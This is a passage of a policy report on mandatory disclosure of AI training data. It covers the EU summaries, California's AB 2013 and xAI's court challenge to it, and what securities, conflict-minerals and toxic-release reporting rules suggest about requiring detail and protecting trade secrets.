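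The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU technology law, has not weakened the duty so far. The part on AI, already adopted, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later but did not change the summaries or their enforcement dates. The part on data is still under negotiation. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October, and Rudl reports that they want to protect trade secrets and let companies use personal data for AI training (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). If that becomes law, developers would risk less by admitting that their training data contains personal information, but they might also have a stronger argument for withholding the details.

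## What did California's disclosure law produce, and can it survive in court?

California's AB 2013 led several developers to publish statements about their training data, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's names any datasets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing to overturn the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November. Such general statements make it hard for xAI to argue that the law destroys trade secrets and for California to show that it helps anyone.

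### Who must publish, and how much

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post documentation of a generative AI system's training data before offering the system to Californians, whether free or paid. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one.

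*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification under the law, which has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It is unclear whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model must describe only its own data or also the original training data, which it may never have seen. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

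The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least twelve topics. The law doesn't define "high-level", and six of the twelve topics begin with "whether". The table shows how the developer of Heron, the invented model from the ladder of disclosure, could address every topic without naming a dataset.

| Topic | A general answer for Heron |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public web pages, licensed publishers, our users and synthetic text |
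| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help Heron understand language |
| Number of data points (ranges allowed) | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text and code |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Some of them |
| Whether they include personal information | They may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | They may |
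| Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Yes, to improve quality |
| When the data was collected | Since 2024, and continuing |
| When the developer first used the datasets | 2025 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

Even if all of this were true, a novelist still couldn't tell whether Heron's training data includes her book. A court might find some of the answers not detailed enough, especially the first, since "sources or owners" could easily be read as requiring names. But the state's Attorney General had issued no guidance on this when Sokhansanj (2026) analysed the case for the Institute for Law & AI in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

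Section 3111 contains no penalty. Popular AI reports that a state legislative committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices. The Attorney General can use that law to seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty for a missing summary would depend on how a court counted violations. It would be $2,500, a trivial sum for a large developer, if the court counted one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million users.

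California doesn't appear to have sued anyone over a summary yet, though its justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. In March 2026, xAI complained that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*).

### What the developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's statement is longer and is organized topic by topic. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the two statements, and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes Anthropic's at length.

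| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Publicly available data, data from partners, data from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Public internet data from its crawler, data from commercial suppliers, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data |
| Copyright | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain | "May include" material covered by other people's rights; some is in the public domain |
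| Collection dates | Since about 2018, and continuing | Depends on the model; refers readers to its system card |

xAI has published a statement too, even while suing. According to Popular AI, it lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston found xAI's and OpenAI's statements "similarly vague", with many of the same faults as Anthropic's, and thought Anthropic's might be the best of the three.

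Anthropic's answer about dates is the clearest failure. It refers readers to the system card, but Johnston found no collection dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public Claude model at the time. Anthropic can evidently provide them, because its EU summary for Claude Opus 5 gives a crawling period to the month. The company also described its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion.

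OpenAI gives dates, but they are confusing. It says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, a year after it published the GPT-3 paper. This is probably because the law covers only systems released since 2022, though the statement doesn't mention that. OpenAI also says data collection started in 2018, five years later than the earliest crawled data in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra. The law requires the dates when the data was collected, not the date when OpenAI itself began collecting.

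Johnston also points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the pirated books that later came out in court, or the books it bought and scanned, unless "commercial arrangements" with suppliers is meant to cover the purchased ones. Anthropic's EU summary at least mentions physical texts, and both companies named Common Crawl in their EU disclosures but not in their California ones.

OpenAI complied much faster in California, though, posting its statement by mid-January 2026, about five months before its earliest known EU summary. That makes sense if the California statement took almost no effort to write. Johnston ran Anthropic's statement through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written, and noticed that the PDF's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Using Claude to write a legal document isn't against the law, but these details suggest that Anthropic spent little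 time on it.

Goodwin expects other developers to base their own statements on these early ones. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is already similar, describing its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". If California accepts such wording, a developer that carefully licensed its data and one that used pirated books could publish the same paragraph. Customers would then learn nothing from comparing the statements, and the first developer would be no closer to proving that its data is better.

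### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague to follow, and forces it to speak. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that it hadn't. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

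The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair payment. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that developers invest heavily in finding good data their rivals aren't using. According to Goodwin, xAI objects to revealing the size, types and purposes of its datasets, and any source "beyond the Internet writ large". With that last phrase, xAI comes close to admitting that a statement as general as OpenAI's would reveal very little about sources.

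Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. Under the bolder one, the law seizes xAI's property outright, as if the government had built a road across its land. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won that argument over trade secrets. A developer with a new filter could comply by stating that it filters its data, without explaining how.

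The more conventional version is that the law is a "regulatory taking", a rule that harms property so much that the government must compensate the owner. Courts weigh the financial harm, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. xAI's best point is that the law reaches back to 2022, because a developer can't un-release an old model to avoid disclosure. Hattingh replies that the industry is too new for anyone to have relied on summaries of training data staying exempt from regulation. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, among other things.

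California's simplest argument is that the law doesn't require anyone to publish trade secrets, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The statements other developers have published make this convincing. Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, xAI would have to show why its own would be more damaging. According to Popular AI, xAI replied on appeal that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather.

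xAI argues that the law is vague, asking whether a developer can simply list "the Internet" as a source or must name sites such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the ruling, shows that Bernal thought the law's list of topics made up for the vagueness of "high-level summary". He also noted that xAI objected to the law not defining "dataset" but used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. He left some questions open, including whether data used to "develop" a system is the same as data used to "train" it.

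### The choice of free-speech test

The compelled-speech claim matters most outside this case. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. How much California must prove depends on which of these tests the courts apply:

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985), for factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | The duty is justified and not unduly burdensome | California |
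| *Central Hudson* (1980), for other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't broader than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| Strict scrutiny, for most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |

xAI says that strict scrutiny applies because California wants to influence what its models say. Its evidence is that supporters of the bill hoped to expose biased data. Bernal found that the language xAI quoted came from a labour federation and that nothing in the law tries to control a model's output. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between products. A customer might, for example, want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

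However, California won only narrowly. Bernal declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood. Consumers' curiosity isn't usually enough to justify compelling speech, and he thought evidence might eventually show that the summaries were of little use. On appeal, xAI argued that curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that the judge was speculating that the state might find a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

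California could offer better reasons. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), the nonprofit where Whitmer and Rashkovich work, told the appeals court that parents care whether a chatbot's training data contained child abuse material, and that companies in regulated industries need to know their legal exposure. The brief compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The evidence that customers would use the label is weaker. xAI could cite the Hugging Face download figures, for instance, to support its argument that people care far more about how well a model works than about its training data.

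Each side can cite a recent ruling from the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In 2024 the court sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A year later it treated the price reports that Oregon requires from drug companies as commercial speech. A summary of training data seems more like the drug-price reports, because it describes how a company made its product and doesn't require an opinion on a controversial subject.

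A broad win for xAI could threaten many other disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the laws in danger include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's reasoning could also reach financial, environmental and health disclosures. Companies have won such cases before, including one over part of a federal rule on minerals from war zones. Even applying the *Central Hudson* test would encourage more lawsuits, since a state would need evidence that each disclosure works. The trade-secret claim is less of a threat to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

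### How much detail can a state require?

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a natural question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, and Bernal has paused the rest of the lawsuit until the Ninth Circuit rules. Developers must keep publishing in the meantime.

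California's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that the law requires so little. If the state amended the law to require the name of every dataset, the vagueness claim would become much weaker, and a novelist or publisher might learn something useful. But the change would also weaken California's answer on trade secrets, because xAI could point to a particular supplier's name and argue that its rivals would pay to know it.

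Keeping the law vague also carries some legal risk. Under *Central Hudson*, California would have to show that the summaries directly serve a substantial interest, and OpenAI's one-page statement is poor evidence of that. The more lenient *Zauderer* test would make a weak law easier to defend, so California might have less reason to demand better summaries if it persuades the court to apply that test.

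The conflict is less severe for well-known public sources such as Common Crawl than for private suppliers. A stricter law could also apply only to new models. Developers would then know the rules before releasing a model in California, and could hardly claim they had expected to keep the information secret.

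## Which features of securities disclosure would suit training data?

Securities law is a good model for how to publish information about training data, but a poor guide to which information matters. Standard forms in one public database, clearly marked redactions and penalties for half-truths would all improve on the current rules in the EU and California. The materiality test would not, because it is based on what matters to investors. The closest precedent in securities law requires companies to trace minerals through their suppliers, and most companies that investigate still report that they can't tell where the minerals came from.

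### How the system works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, and must keep reporting after that.

| Feature | What a US public company must do |
|---|---|
| Regular reports | File an annual report and quarterly reports |
| Event reports | Report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, usually within four business days |
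| Materiality | Disclose many kinds of fact only if they would matter to a reasonable investor |
| Public database | File standard forms in EDGAR, which anyone can search for free |
| Outside audit | Pay independent accountants to check its annual financial statements |
| Liability | Answer to the SEC and to investors for false statements and misleading omissions |
| Confidential treatment | File its important contracts, but it may black out terms that are immaterial and that it keeps private, if it marks each gap |

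Under the Supreme Court's 1976 definition, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $500 million, which would be enormous for a start-up but fairly minor for Google.

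Companies can often legally stay silent about material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission. Under that rule, they can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. The court illustrated the difference by comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. A stricter law for prospectuses also covers leaving out facts that the rules required.

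### What happened when more firms had to disclose

If unraveling worked perfectly, these laws would add very little. George Benston (1973) found that about three-fifths of the New York Stock Exchange firms he studied already published their sales before a 1934 law required it. He found no clear difference between their share returns and those of the other firms once the law applied.

A later extension of the law seems to have had a much larger effect. In 1964 Congress applied the same requirements to large firms whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these firms with similar ones on the exchanges, which already had to disclose. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected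 firms returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison group. The shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the firms had started to comply.

Some of the gain may have been a transfer from insiders, who could no longer take as much advantage of outside shareholders, rather than new wealth. The three economists couldn't say how much. Either way, investors evidently valued disclosure that most of these firms could have chosen to make earlier.

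This result is hard to apply to training data because it depends on a share price. When investors learn more about a firm, they may pay more for its shares, so the owners who had to disclose get some of the benefit. A developer gets no similar benefit when a novelist learns that it used her book, because she doesn't pay it more for the information.

Firms may leave a market if disclosure costs them more than it's worth. In 1999, a rule change required small companies whose shares appeared on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic price-quoting service, to start filing with the SEC or leave. *Economic consequences of SEC disclosure regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that about three-quarters of the companies that hadn't been filing left, usually for a less regulated market called the Pink Sheets. Companies that already filed saw their share prices rise, and their shares became permanently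 easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz think disclosure by some firms made the whole market more credible.

AI developers have no equivalent of the Pink Sheets, because avoiding the EU's rules means giving up European customers. A list of data sources is also much cheaper to produce than audited accounts. Mass exit therefore seems less likely, although small developers might delay or skip a European release. Like existing filers, a developer such as IBM might gain if its rivals had to publish comparable information, because customers could then see how much better its data was.

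The most relevant of these studies is about coal and other mines, because the disclosed information was not meant for estimating profits. Since 2010, mine owners registered with the SEC have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, and to report the most dangerous ones within days. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares their mines with mines whose owners weren't registered. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. These safety improvements came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

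All of these records were already on a government website. Moving them to where investors and journalists looked was apparently enough to change how companies ran their mines. But an explosion killed 29 miners at a public company's mine in April 2010, just before the law passed, and other public companies may have become more careful because of it.

If the result holds, requiring Google or Meta to link to their EU training data summaries in their annual reports might make them take more care over that data. But the mine owners were reporting violations that government inspectors had found. Nobody inspects training data in the same way, so a developer would only be repeating its own description.

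### The conflict-minerals rule

In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make public companies report on their use of tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbours, where armed groups were making money from the mines. The task resembles asking a developer where its data came from, since the company filing the report may be many steps away from the original source. The rule works like this:

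1. A company decides whether its products need any of the four minerals.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", in practice usually a survey of its suppliers.
3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may come from the region, and not from scrap, it must investigate the source and every change of hands, then file a report.
4. An independent auditor checks the report. SEC staff said in 2014 that they would expect this only from companies that call a product "DRC conflict free".

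The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) that 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 carried out the full investigation, but that 62% of those still couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the region. That share hasn't clearly fallen over the years. It was 67% in 2015 (GAO, 2016) and 53% in 2022, and the more recent estimates have margins of error of up to 10 points.

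Suppliers are a large part of the problem. A company may have about 1,000 of them, and GAO found that 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Smelters are the natural place to check, because relatively few of them process most of the world's supply, but they consider the origin of their minerals commercially sensitive. Some of the programmes that audit them therefore don't give companies at the end of the supply chain enough information to name the source country. These programmes either tell customers only whether the country is high-risk or low-risk, or publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover.

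Only 15% of the companies that investigated could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. As Dye's theory would predict, a firm with bad news can hide among those that really don't know, in this case by not investigating thoroughly. A training-data rule that accepted "unknown" as an answer would have the same weakness.

The audit requirement made this worse. A company has to pay for an audit only if it wants to advertise good news, so the rule adds a cost to the disclosure that unraveling depends on. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample used the "conflict free" label, and only seven of the 1,017 filers submitted an audit. If a developer had to pay for an audit before claiming that its data was fully licensed, but could file an uninformative disclosure without one, it would probably file the uninformative disclosure.

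Training data should be easier to trace than minerals in some ways. A crawler can save the address of each web page it collects, whereas gold from different mines looks the same once a refinery has melted it together. Common Crawl publishes the address of every page in its archive. Fine-tuning datasets are more like minerals because they often pass through several intermediaries, and the Data Provenance Initiative found that their licences often omit restrictions set by the original sources. Synthetic text is the hardest to trace, because a developer can name the model that wrote it but may know nothing about that model's training data.

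### What the rule cost and what it achieved

The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites an estimate from a 2015 press report that companies spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. If the estimate covers the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, they spent an average of about $540,000 and 4,500 hours each. Most AI developers buy data from far fewer than 1,000 suppliers, so a similar inquiry should cost them less, unless the law also made them find the owner of every web page.

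The committee's chairman and vice-chairman wrote the letter to persuade President Trump to end the rule, so they left out GAO's more favourable findings, such as the view among experts and companies that the rule encouraged better tracking of minerals. But their main point about results is fair. GAO found no sign that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines, possibly because gold is easier to smuggle than the other minerals. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods.

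The reporting form was meant to reduce a war, an unusually ambitious goal that a training-data rule wouldn't need to meet. But the shift towards gold is a warning that people move to whatever a rule covers least well. The EU's form already has such a gap for pages taken from Common Crawl.

A free-speech challenge to the rule also partly succeeded, which matters for California. The original rule made some companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC struck down that requirement in 2014, and again in 2015 after reconsidering. The majority objected that it forced a company to "confess blood on its hands". They refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, partly because the statement wasn't advertising. They said the requirement would fail that test anyway,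 because the statement was controversial and the government had no good evidence that requiring it would help.

The companies still had to file the rest of the report. A law that requires a developer to disclose which datasets it used and when it collected them is therefore safer than one that makes it declare that its model is "not free of infringing works". The Ninth Circuit doesn't have to follow the Washington court in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, but xAI can use the same argument about evidence.

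Since April 2017, SEC staff have not recommended action against companies that skip the full investigation. Companies must still make the basic inquiry and file a short form, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Some people in the industry told GAO that companies took the staff's 2017 statement to mean that the SEC wouldn't penalise anyone under the conflict-minerals rule. Yet according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, the number of filers fell by less than a quarter, from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. It rose slightly the next year. One person told GAO that companies keep filing because they fear losing customers.

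This is a better record than AI developers had in the EU's first year without fines, when most published nothing. One likely reason is that the conflict-minerals filers already had lawyers and accountants filing SEC forms every quarter, so a few more pages were a small addition. Those pages may not be useful, however. In its form for 2025, Corning, the glass maker, confirmed that some of its products contain one or more of the four minerals and referred readers to an attached report.

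The rule may not last much longer. A bill to repeal it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), cleared committee in March, and the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) has also asked the government to end it.

### Why investors are the wrong test

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence so far of what investors learn about training data. The company confidentially submitted a draft on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published the filing on 26 October. The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

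Anthropic's IPO filing states that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to training AI models, or how to interpret open-source licences, which matter for code. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) includes the passage and describes it as a good-faith defence of fair use combined with a warning about liability. The warning is useful to someone deciding whether to buy shares, but a company can give it without naming any datasets.

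SEC rules generally let companies omit a lawsuit for damages if the amount is below 10% of their current assets, counting similar cases together. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If all of that counts as current assets, the threshold is about $13 billion. The $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books is well below that, and an ordinary author's claim would be far lower. A company must still report a case below the threshold if investors would find it important for another reason, and Anthropic does discuss copyright.

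OpenAI is in a similar position. The $8.1 billion it could owe publishers at the statutory minimum is less than 1% of the $852 billion valuation reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors might reasonably worry about a much larger award, but they still wouldn't need to know whose books were involved.

Investors complain when a prospectus leaves out something they care about. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warned in its May prospectus of regulatory risks to the business and of infringement by the Grok chatbot's output, according to MLex (2026). SOC Investment Group, an investor group, then objected to omissions about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes omissions about staff departures and whether xAI's assets had lost value.

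Materiality also depends on a company's size, so the same contract can be important for the seller of data and trivial for the buyer. Reddit's 2024 prospectus reported data-licensing deals worth $203 million in total, a large sum for a company whose revenue was $804 million the year before. Reuters reported that Google's deal with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year. That was around 0.02% of Google's annual revenue, so the deal's size gave Google no reason to disclose it to shareholders.

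Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about risks to the public. A separate document seems right for training data too, because disclosures added to the existing securities filings would still be written for investors. They would also leave out many developers, since companies that don't sell shares to the public, such as Midjourney and Mistral, don't submit these filings.

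The SEC is unlikely to widen its disclosure rules soon. On 29 May 2026 it proposed to rescind its 2024 climate disclosure rules, a move that Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes as a return to materiality. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants "the minimum effective dose of regulation", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*.

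A threshold based on volume has much the same fault as one based on money. Under the EU form's 3% rule for naming public datasets, OpenAI could have left out Wikipedia and Books1, which made up about 0.6% and 2.4% of the text it had available for GPT-3. Securities law does better with environmental proceedings brought by a government. Companies must report them if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a higher figure they choose, up to $1 million, so the threshold stays low no matter how rich the company is. For training data, the equivalent would be to require every developer to disclose some facts, such as whether it used a pirate library, however little text came from it.

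### The parts worth copying

The central database is the easiest feature to copy, and its benefits don't depend on investors. If developers had to file in one place, the AI Accountability Lab wouldn't have to hunt for EU summaries, and a missing one would be obvious on the day it was due. Standard fields would also let a publisher search every developer's domain list at once.

Annual reports suit training data less well. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names three GPT-5 models that the company used to generate data. A company that releases models that quickly would often be reporting on one it had already replaced. The securities rule for sudden events would fit better. A developer could file whenever it released a model, and again within a few days if it discovered illegal material or withdrew a dataset.

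Liability for half-truths would help with misleadingly vague statements. Suppose Heron's developer says it used "publicly available data" when some of the books came from a pirate site. Under the securities rule, an investor could argue that the phrase was misleading without that fact. The rule can also apply when a company says something "may" happen that already has. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. OpenAI's statement in California that its data "may be protected by copyright" has a similar problem, since a large web crawl certainly includes copyrighted work.

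On its own, though, this kind of liability encourages companies to say less, because a developer that describes nothing can't tell a half-truth. It works in a prospectus because companies must also cover a list of required subjects. They protect themselves by mentioning every risk they can think of, which may be why Mowshowitz calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". To avoid this, a form for training data would need questions with definite answers, such as names and dates.

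A more basic difference is that honest disclosure helps protect a firm from suits by investors but exposes a developer to suits by copyright owners. A firm that warns investors about a problem is harder to sue for fraud if the problem later lowers the share price, while a developer that discloses its use of pirated books gives the copyright owners evidence. Investors can also measure their loss by the fall in the share price, but a novelist who believed a false summary of training data may have lost only time. So a regulator would probably have to enforce the rule, or the law would have to set a fixed sum for people misled by a false summary.

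Outside audits could work well for some claims, because an auditor could sample the training data instead of reading trillions of tokens. Books made up 4.5% of the original LLaMA's training mix, so a random sample of 100 passages would have a 99% chance of including at least one from a book. If a source supplied only 1% of the mix, the auditor would need about 300 passages for a 95% chance. The auditor could then check where each passage came from and whether the public summary mentioned that source.

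An audit only works if the developer hands over the real training data. Financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has. An auditor of training data could check the data against suppliers' invoices and the crawler's logs, but a pirate site won't confirm a download. Accountants have agreed standards, and since 2003 a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. Without similar standards and inspections, audits of training data could end up as unreliable as TRUSTe's seals. The conflict-minerals rule suggests that every large developer should have to be audited, not just those that want to claim clean data.

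Confidential treatment, which lets companies redact parts of their filings, may be the best answer to developers' worries about revealing their suppliers and methods. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016), in *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering*, found that almost 40% of companies going public made such redactions. Since 2019, companies have generally been able to redact without asking the SEC first, but they must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full version and an explanation. Chemical reporting laws have their own tests for trade-secret claims.

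Readers learn more from a visible redaction than from the phrase "proprietary mix". If a developer listed 12 licensed suppliers and blacked out three names, a publisher would know that those three deals existed, and a regulator could check that the names were really secret. The SEC's requirement that redacted terms be immaterial would need to change, because a term can be immaterial to shareholders and still be the one fact an author needs. A developer should be able to hide its filters and the names of a few private suppliers, but not the name of a pirate library, which its rivals can already find.

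## Which features of environmental reporting would suit training data?

Environmental law handles trade secrets better than the AI disclosure rules in the EU or California. An American factory that wants to hide the name of a chemical must justify the claim, give the regulator the full report and publish a general description of the chemical. Many drilling companies faced no such requirements when they reported what was in their fracking fluids, and the share of ingredients they withheld grew. Environmental reporting is a less useful model for measurement. Factories mostly estimate their own pollution, and reported pollution has sometimes fallen more than actual pollution. Training data would be even harder to check, because it has no natural unit like the kilogram and nothing like a pollution monitor to measure it.

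### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The inventory mostly covers routine pollution that is deliberate and legal. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it as a last-minute addition to a law about chemical emergencies. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in it at the time.

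Most of the rules in the table come from EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026). The thresholds are from J. J. Keller's *Chemicals and reporting thresholds*, and the length of the list is from ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026).

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 799 named chemicals and 33 categories |
| Who reports | Sites in listed industries with the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees |
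| Usual thresholds | 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) a year made or processed, or 10,000 pounds otherwise used |
| Threshold for PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" | 100 pounds |
| What they report | How much they released to air, water and land, and how much waste they treated, recycled or sent elsewhere |
| How often | One form per chemical per site, by 1 July each year |
| Who is responsible | A senior manager, who certifies the form |
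| Penalties | Fines for not reporting, or for errors such as leaving out a major source |

EPA estimates that each form takes 22 to 36 hours to complete. It publishes the data in a free database, and more than 21,000 sites reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025).

In 1985, Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. Their own first reports later added up to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much, which surprised almost everyone.

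The EPA can add chemicals and industries to the inventory. It added metal mines in 1998, and the next year 108 mines accounted for about half of all reported releases, so the inventory had missed the biggest polluters for a decade. In February 2026, the EPA added another PFAS chemical (Water Online, 2026).

### How a factory keeps a secret

A factory can hide the name of a chemical from the public, but not the amount. eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims* gives the procedure:

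1. The factory sends the EPA a complete form that names the chemical and marks the name as a trade secret.
2. It prepares a public copy that replaces the name with a general class describing the chemical's structure.
3. It answers six sets of questions. These cover how it protects the secret, whom it has told, why competitors would want the information, how disclosure would hurt it, and whether a rival could find the chemical by analysing the product.
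4. A senior manager signs the answers, and the factory publishes a version of these too.

Anyone can petition the EPA to release the name. The law also allows fines for frivolous claims and lets doctors learn the name if they need it to treat a patient.

Few companies use the procedure. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the EPA's estimate that 55 sites will make claims, at a total cost of $527,092 a year. Each site would spend roughly $9,600 and 128 hours. The estimate covers several kinds of chemical report, so even fewer sites may be hiding chemical names in the inventory. Most factories may have no secret chemicals, but having to explain a claim in a signed statement probably also discourages weak claims.

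The procedure would suit training data if regulators changed what a company can hide. For Heron, the invented model from the ladder of disclosure, the two versions might look like this:

| What the developer tells the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| It licensed 3 million articles from a named newspaper group | "A licensed archive from a group of US regional newspapers" |
| It keeps web pages that score above 0.8 on a filter trained on exam answers | "A quality filter trained on educational text" |
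| It downloaded 200,000 books from a named pirate library | The same, including the name |

The developer couldn't hide the pirate library or a famous public dataset, because rivals already know about both. Under the EPA's questions, Anthropic would have had to explain how a competitor could gain from learning the name of each of the largest public datasets behind Claude 4, rather than simply calling them proprietary.

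The public descriptions would have to be specific enough to be useful to the people who read them. For example, a newspaper's staff who read the description in the first row would at least know to ask whether their publisher had sold the articles.

Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) describes a company official who tried to work out his own firm's production process from public records on its emissions and permits, and got within a few percentage points. A regulator would therefore have to consider what a developer's disclosures reveal together, which takes more expertise than checking for blank fields.

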